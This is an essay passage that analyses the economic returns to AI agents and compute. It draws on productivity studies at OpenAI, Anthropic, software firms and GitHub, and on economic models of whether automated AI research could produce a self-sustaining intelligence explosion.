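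The elasticity of translation speed with respect to training compute was therefore only about 0.06. At that rate, doubling a translator's speed would take roughly 200,000 times the compute. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2025), Merali repeated the experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of model progress cut the time they needed by 8%, and larger training runs accounted for 56% of that gain. The benefits were smaller on tasks that required the model to use tools over several steps.

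Value grew far more slowly with compute in these experiments than Altman's view suggests, most likely because people still had to read the material, check the model's work and write the final version, which a better model speeds up very little. The results are good evidence about assistants but a poor guide to agents that do the whole job.

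## How much finished work follows when companies use more AI labour

The translators and consultants in Merali's experiments did most of the work themselves, with help from a model. At OpenAI, agents have worked more hours than the research staff since about June 2026. Software companies have also shifted more of their work to agents, and their records show how much of the extra work reaches a finished product.

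### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

OpenAI's mid-August figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday counts the agents that researchers start and any agents that those agents start. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, calculates that this equals 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day. The figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. An agent might spend a day on something a person would finish in an hour, or finish in an hour something that would take a person a day.

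The median researcher was then using more than $600 of tokens a day at list prices, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000. In January, agents mostly wrote code. By August they were also answering many more technical questions and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning still used very few of their tokens. OpenAI also found that its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. It warns that its supply of compute had also grown a great deal, which may explain some of the increase.

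Over the previous six months, researchers still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If each such task needs 15 minutes of a researcher's attention, a researcher who does nothing else can look after 32 tasks in an eight-hour day, and agents beyond that number have to wait.

Agents have since become more independent. According to OpenAI's November update, the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed alone rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. The share that failed or needed help fell only from 87% to 65%. If people spend their time only on those tasks, each person can now oversee about a third more tasks in total. A later fall from 10% to 5% would double the number each person can oversee. Better agents may therefore free up little human time at first and much more once few tasks need human help.

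### 124 times the tokens and 1.6 times the experiments

Naam compares a 124-fold rise in the typical OpenAI researcher's token use with a rise of only 1.6-fold in experiments per researcher. If the tokens caused all the extra experiments, the elasticity of experiments with respect to tokens is about 0.1, and doubling token use again would increase experiments by only 7%.

The first number comes from OpenAI's September report. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* describes it as a 124-fold rise since December in "output" for the typical research employee. "Output" here almost certainly means output tokens, the text that models generate, and not research. A few months earlier, OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* used the same kind of count and reported that the median researcher's use in June 2026 was 56 times its November 2025 level. The second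 number seems to have been read off OpenAI's chart of experiments per active experimenter.

The comparison can understate the returns to AI labour because token use started from almost nothing. Tom Tunguz, an investor, reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the median researcher was spending just $14 a day on agents in late March. Suppose that in December a researcher did 100 units of work and the agents added half a unit. If tokens and the agents' work both then grow 124-fold, the agents add 62 units, and the total rises from 100.5 to 162, a 1.6-fold increase. Every token in this example is as productive as the first, but comparing total work with tokens gives an elasticity of only 0.1.

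We therefore can't tell from Naam's comparison whether returns to agents are falling steeply or not at all, but it does show that growth in token use is a very poor measure of growth in research. The 1.6 also gives us a rough value for the agents' time. If agents caused the whole increase, 3.1 agent-workdays added as much as 0.6 of a human workday, so each was worth about a fifth of a person's day. This assumes that experiments are a fair measure of research, but some experiments are far larger or more useful than others, and agents do much work that isn't counted.

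A better test would start now, when agents do a substantial share of the work. *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (Infobae, 2026) reports that by October each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. If that figure doubles again and the number of experiments barely rises, the low starting point will no longer be a good explanation for the small increase.

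### A company that doubled its pull requests

Programmers propose a change to a shared program by opening a pull request. A colleague usually reviews the change before someone merges it into the program. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase AI caused, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Developers chose when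 to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

The developers don't seem to have met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. Reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change, didn't rise as a share of all pull requests.

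Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests rose about 1.7-fold. The elasticity is roughly 0.18, but this comparison also starts from a low base. The company paid about $814 more per developer each month and got about 18 more pull requests, or $45 for each additional one. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, $45 pays for 18 minutes of an engineer's time. This calculation leaves out the engineers' own time and a second AI tool, and it attributes the whole increase to AI. Even so, an elasticity well below 1 clearly didn't make the tool a bad purchase.

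Review became the bottleneck, as the company's pull requests tripled but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The gain also depended on which code people worked on. After adopting AI, developers produced about 44% more pull requests in repositories (stores of program code) created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Newer repositories also use more modern technology, so the difference may not be due to age itself.

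### More code, but few more releases

After a pull request is merged, the code must pass through further stages before it becomes software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers through these stages on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because by the time of adoption many developers who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately.

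The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version packaged for people to use.

| Stage | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
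| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that each stage adds. Their estimates imply an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between the code that arrives at a stage and the human effort there. If the two had equal weight and human effort stayed fixed, unlimited code would raise the stage's output by about 26%.

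Counting releases may understate the benefit, because a release can contain more improvements than it used to. The study also can't measure quality directly and leaves out most of the software that companies build for themselves. But the pattern continues after release. Demirer and colleagues found that in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, the number of new apps rose but their total use during their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

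He's and Demirer's results are compatible. Pull requests doubled at one company and more than doubled among developers on GitHub. On GitHub, the gain shrank mostly between lines of code and files, and between pull requests and projects. How much finished work AI produces therefore depends heavily on whether we count lines, files, pull requests or projects as finished.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

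Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to infer from this how much more research each person does. He says that the conclusion is his own and that others at METR disagree.

Kwa divides a researcher's work into code and everything else, such as thinking, planning experiments and writing up results. In the simplest version of his model, output is

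Y = N^β × O^(1 − β),

where N is the amount of code, O is the amount of other work and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. He sets β at one half, roughly the middle of what people he asked found reasonable. He also assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work. Eight times the code then multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This formula fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at 1. A lower value doesn't shrink the result much, because researchers can change how they spend their time.

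| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less time coding. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would leave them much more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute for other work, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much code. Output rises nearly threefold in both cases. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimated increase falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times.

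The estimate's main weakness is that the amount of code may overstate how much useful work was done. In an early-2025 trial at METR, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also use AI to write code that matters too little to write by hand. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it is nearly worthless, useful code has grown only 2.7-fold and the simple formula gives 1.6. The model also assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done, but some may code with AI simply because they enjoy it. Kwa considers all these problems and still thinks 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate.

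Demirer's results are a reason to lower the estimate. Kwa's simple formula predicts that the 17.3-fold rise in lines of code they report would produce about four times the output, but releases rose by only 30%. Anthropic's researchers aren't typical GitHub users, and a release isn't a unit of research, but lines of code can evidently grow many times faster than finished work. A doubling of researchers' output at Anthropic is plausible, though the eightfold figure is weak evidence for it.

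Even a 2.8-fold rise in researchers' output would make the company's progress less than 2.8 times as fast, because experiments also need compute. Kwa cites an estimate that research progress rises with labour to the power of 0.55. By that estimate, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast. We can't work out the returns to AI labour from any of these numbers without knowing how much compute Anthropic's agents used to write the code.

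### Would the gaps remain if AI did the checking?

At OpenAI and in the software studies, people still choose much of the work, help the agents and check at least some of the results. The evidence therefore comes from a transition in which the work done by AI is growing very quickly and the work done by people is hardly growing. Returns could be different in an economy where AI does the people's part too. In Restrepo's model, returns become nearly proportional once agents also do enough of the checking, even if checking takes them more compute than writing.

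He's company had partly done this, and its experience is the best evidence that the gap can close. Automated review spread to most pull requests, the volume of merged work tripled, and neither reverts nor quick bug fixes suggested a sudden fall in quality. OpenAI's agents were also best at a kind of checking. Without help, they completed 79% of requests to monitor training runs, compared with 25% of requests to write code for running models.

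But the quality measures are crude. A flaw that nobody notices for a year doesn't produce a revert, and a copy of the model that wrote the code may miss the model's mistakes when reviewing it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. Less human checking therefore doesn't prove that AI has become good at checking. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers still complain that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close review.

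*Lossy self-improvement* argues that loss and repetition increase as developers put more agents and compute on a problem. If that is right, output would still grow less than proportionally even with no people involved. The He and Demirer studies can't settle this, because they measure the effects of people adopting AI, not of doubling a fully automated workforce.

Better AI review would probably help most in software, where it could help close the gap between how much code is written and how much is merged, since more compute can supply both the code and the review. It would help much less in biology when researchers are waiting for cells to grow, and untested hypotheses may pile up if AI suggests them faster than laboratories can test them. Better review also can't give people more time to use new apps, although software that companies build for their own agents wouldn't depend on that time.

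## AI research, where the output raises the returns to compute

When the software company's agents write accounting programs, the programs go to customers and the company has as many agents as before. If the agents instead find a way to run themselves with half the operations, the same chips can run twice as many of them, and the larger team can look for the next improvement. The output of AI research comes back as effective compute. Engineers also use computers to design better chips, but new chips take years to reach a data centre. A company can install a better algorithm on the chips it already has almost at once, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

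### When each improvement pays for the next

In Forethought's report on this loop, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine a company that has fully automated its AI research and never buys another chip. It starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. But improvements get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more papers. The table shows what happens if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and if it takes only one and a half times as many.

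| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (rising by half) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If the papers triple, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, and progress keeps slowing. If they rise by half, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. That implies infinitely many doublings within eight months, so at least one of the assumptions must fail before then.

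Economists use r for the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress on fixed hardware speeds up only if r is above 1. After the first few rounds, r is about 0.63 in the slowing example and 1.71 in the accelerating one.

The same number, r, determines how much extra chips raise effective compute. If the company doubles its chips once, research effort doubles, which eventually yields r doublings of efficiency. Those efficiency gains increase research effort further, which yields another r² doublings, and so on. Effective compute therefore doubles 1 + r + r² + … times, which comes to 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. In the slowing example, that is 2.7 doublings, so twice the chips eventually give about 6.5 times the effective compute. Even a feedback loop that slows down can therefore make returns to compute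 much more than proportional. If r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and in the accelerating example a company with twice the chips reaches every later level of efficiency in half the time.

### How quickly improvements get harder to find

Researchers estimate r from historical data on human research by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Chan and colleagues use estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but the uncertainty ranges for two of the three extend below 1.

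These figures measure how much less compute it takes to *train* a model of a given quality. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to *run* one, which may fall at a different rate. Counting authors of papers is also a crude way to measure research effort.

Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4, because the historical figures leave out much of the gain from better use of finished models and from new capabilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more chips every year and researchers in a software-only loop wouldn't. Both adjustments are guesses, and the final range allows for either a loop that dies out or one that accelerates rapidly.

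Progress could still be fast even if each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, efficiency grows about thirtyfold in the first year. Because a fixed set of chips can do only so much, r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how far away that point is.

### How much faster do more researchers go?

In Eth and Davidson's example, two researchers write papers twice as fast as one. Chan and colleagues use a more general formula,

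dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ,

where A is the quality of the software, E is research labour and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The exponent λ is the parallel-work penalty again, and r equals λ/β. Averaging the estimates for the three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Doubling research labour then makes software improve 2^1.40, or about 2.6, times as fast.

This value is surprising because economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, and Ord's estimate for teams of agents was 0.5 to 0.7. But a lower λ doesn't by itself mean that the loop dies out. We can infer more about the ratio r from the historical record than about λ alone, so anyone who lowers λ must also lower β to fit the same record. The table keeps r at 1.39 and, like Chan and colleagues, starts from today's pace, at which efficiency doubles in 4.5 months.

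| λ | Effect of doubling research labour | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.6 times the pace | 76% | 1.4 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 82% | 1.9 years |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 89% | 3.1 years |

The table leaves out the moment of automation, when the choice of λ matters more. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could supply the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level AI cost no more to run than current models, whereas leading companies employ thousands. If research labour suddenly rose a thousandfold and λ were 1.4, progress would be 16,000 times as fast and efficiency would double every 12 minutes. With λ at 0.6, it would double about every two days. Neither rate is believable for work that involves training and testing models, and Chan and colleagues warn that economists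 have checked these formulas only against growth of a few per cent a year.

At the other extreme, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If his figure measures the same thing as r, then r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and doubling the chips would eventually multiply effective compute by only 2.2 to 2.4.

He points to how little research AI could do alone at OpenAI in the first seven months of 2026. Models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and on 80% of tasks that would take about 15 minutes. Benchmark trends suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol should have an 80% success rate on tasks of about four hours. This is good evidence that the research still depended on people. It is much weaker evidence about a laboratory that no longer needs them, the case that both Eth and Davidson and Chan and colleagues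 model. The share of work that AI does alone is also changing quickly. At Anthropic, according to Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

### Experiments need chips too

Testing an idea for a better training method requires training models. If an automated laboratory has a thousand times as many researchers but can run no more experiments than before, most of their ideas will have to wait to be tested.

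In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can replace experiments. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution from how much more compute each company bought per employee as compute became much cheaper relative to wages.

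Two ways of measuring the compute input gave contradictory estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. When the input was compute itself, the elasticity was 2.58, so the two were strong substitutes. When the input was the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, the estimate was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

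The same facts can imply different elasticities of substitution between compute and labour, depending on whether we measure compute itself or the number of full-size experiments. Suppose a laboratory's staff and wages stay the same while the price of compute falls to a tenth of its previous level, and the laboratory responds by buying 100 times as much. Measured in compute, the elasticity is 2, and the laboratory appears to switch readily to the cheaper input. But if its largest model now takes 100 times as much compute to train, the laboratory can run exactly as many full-size experiments as before, and each costs ten times as much. Measured in experiments, the elasticity is zero, because the laboratory has paid the higher price without replacing any experiments with labour.

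The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, so the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong. The high estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowers it to 0.89, and any value below 1 means that experiments eventually limit research.

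Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, so a fixed set of chips can run more of them. That helps only if small experiments remain informative. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms also make the largest model more powerful, and an experiment at that model's full scale still takes as many chips as before.

The better reply is that researchers don't need full-size experiments. If they can learn as much from a model trained with a thousandth of the compute, they can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu treat this multiplier as constant, but a large AI workforce might raise it by choosing tests more carefully, catching bugs before runs start and stopping runs once the answer is clear. It might also work on improvements that need little training, such as better tools and instructions for existing models.

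OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models only partly supports this reply. Predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than finding out which of many new methods will work at that scale. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute and relatively small gains at low compute. Researchers who tested it only on small models could have underrated it.

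A shortage of experiments makes extra AI researchers less valuable and extra chips more valuable. If the company doubles its chips and divides them between agents and experiments in the same proportion as before, it has twice as much of both, and research effort doubles in Whitfill and Wu's formula. It loses this benefit if it also doubles the size of its largest training run, because each full-size experiment then takes twice as many chips and the company can run no more of them than before.

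Experiments also take time. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought) shows that growth can't become infinite in finite time unless the time for each round of the loop rapidly approaches zero. If every round triples efficiency but takes three months, efficiency grows 81-fold a year, which is extremely fast but still exponential. Leading training runs can take three months or more, but Eth and Davidson expect companies to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten them. After a thirtyfold gain, a company could train in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute.

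### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study how strong the loop is while people are still part of it, whereas most of these models begin with full automation. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which one extra point takes about 15% more effective compute. They estimate that r is about 1 for research effort of all kinds, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. A 15% increase in research effort then raises efficiency by about 15%, enough for one more point. The loop can therefore sustain itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research 15% more productive.

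So far, AI's effect on productivity seems to have fallen short of the required strength. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point, which is a little under 60% of the required strength. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research output rises by less than staff productivity because it also depends on experiments.

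The threshold is just as uncertain. In one estimate they cite, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the required gain falls to about 7% per point, and the loop would already be strong enough. They also expect the gain per point to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains why an acceleration might stop soon after it starts. Suppose two procedures each account for half of the compute a model uses, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress on that procedure may be explosive, but even if it eventually needs no compute, the model becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such short bursts of rapid progress, especially where results are easy to check. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms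 without becoming much better at other work in the economy.

A measurement from October can be used in this model. *TasteVal* (2026) tested research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and found that the value AI gets from a given amount of experimental compute doubles with every 4.6 points on the index. That is about 15% a point, almost exactly the threshold, but it applies only to the part of research spending that goes to experiments AI directs. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only under the more optimistic assumptions about how much a better model adds to research labour. It doesn't sustain itself at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The result appears to depend as much on the model's structure as on the measurement, since in the AI Futures Project's model the same measurement raises the share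 of simulations in which better taste alone causes runaway progress from 51% to 88%.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that a single r treats many weak researchers as equal to one brilliant researcher. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work each chip does on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its tasks ever faster but still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

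With his central numbers, automating half of research tasks would raise research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour. Automating 90% would raise the limit to more than 360-fold, because every human researcher could work on the remaining tenth. The limit rises so steeply that capability is probably not the main obstacle. Tadepalli estimates the return to research effort at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must be above 1.

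When he varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of simulations. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, and his model omits experimental compute. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of simulations, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves mattered more than all the other inputs combined.

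Published estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress differ widely. In one, the compute needed to run a model of fixed quality falls by a factor of 3.2 a year. Another, which includes only improvements that work equally well at every scale, is a gain of 9% a year, which would put the return at about 0.1. If most algorithmic progress depends on larger training runs, past progress is a poor guide to what a laboratory could achieve on fixed hardware. Chips would then be worth more than the software-only models imply, because companies would need them to benefit from better algorithms.

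Tadepalli's estimate for capability is also open to question, because he infers the share of tasks that AI can do from METR's time horizons. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Because his model uses only growth rates, Naam's gap between benchmarks and real research doesn't matter if the horizons for both grow at the same rate. But OpenAI's 15-minute horizon was about the same in July as over the year to that point. Its later improvement on longer tasks suggests that the stall didn't last.

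### Anthropic's acceleration and Google DeepMind's steady pace

The best measurement of this feedback loop in practice comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. They found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by scores on its version of the capabilities index. Having ruled out faster growth in training compute, METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

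The estimated size of the acceleration depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods of analysing the scores, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

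Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. METR saw no significant bottlenecks ahead, but Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

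We can use METR's figures to estimate roughly how much AI has sped up algorithmic progress. We assume that half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from training compute and half from better algorithms, which is close to what Whitfill and colleagues found for time horizons. If compute's contribution continued at the same rate, algorithmic progress must have become about 2.8 times as fast to produce a 1.9-fold overall speed-up. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it roughly doubled the pace of algorithmic progress.

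Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore came with nearly twice the gain in capability that it used to. Comparing only training compute with test scores would suggest that larger training runs had become more productive, when the cause was better research. But compute may still account for much of the improvement, because the AI systems that helped with the research use inference compute, and a company can increase capability by running more of them. We can't calculate the return on that compute without knowing how much Anthropic used.

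According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right and the gain had applied throughout, a doubling of algorithmic progress would imply an elasticity of only about 0.3 with respect to research labour. The staff probably overestimated the gain, and much of it probably came too recently to affect the models METR measured.

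A doubling doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, either, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing and the threshold for a self-sustaining loop assumes fixed hardware. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and other research inputs grow threefold, a loop with only about 30% of the strength needed to sustain itself would eventually double the pace of algorithmic progress. That is stronger than Naam's estimate and weaker than the one Cunningham and colleagues derive from staff surveys. If the loop is that strong, Anthropic's returns to compute are already higher than they would be without it, but progress would slow if the company stopped adding chips.

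By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to greater compute and organisational investment. That looks like an ordinary return to compute, with little sign of feedback.

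A month later, The News International reported an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements could both have been true in October, though the laboratory's models may also have become more useful to its researchers in the meantime. If improvements get harder to find as quickly as AI adds research labour, progress stays at the same pace but would have slowed without AI. The return to the compute that runs research agents could therefore be substantial even if the trend is steady. To measure that return, a laboratory could give similar research teams different amounts of compute for their agents and compare how much each team improves the algorithms.
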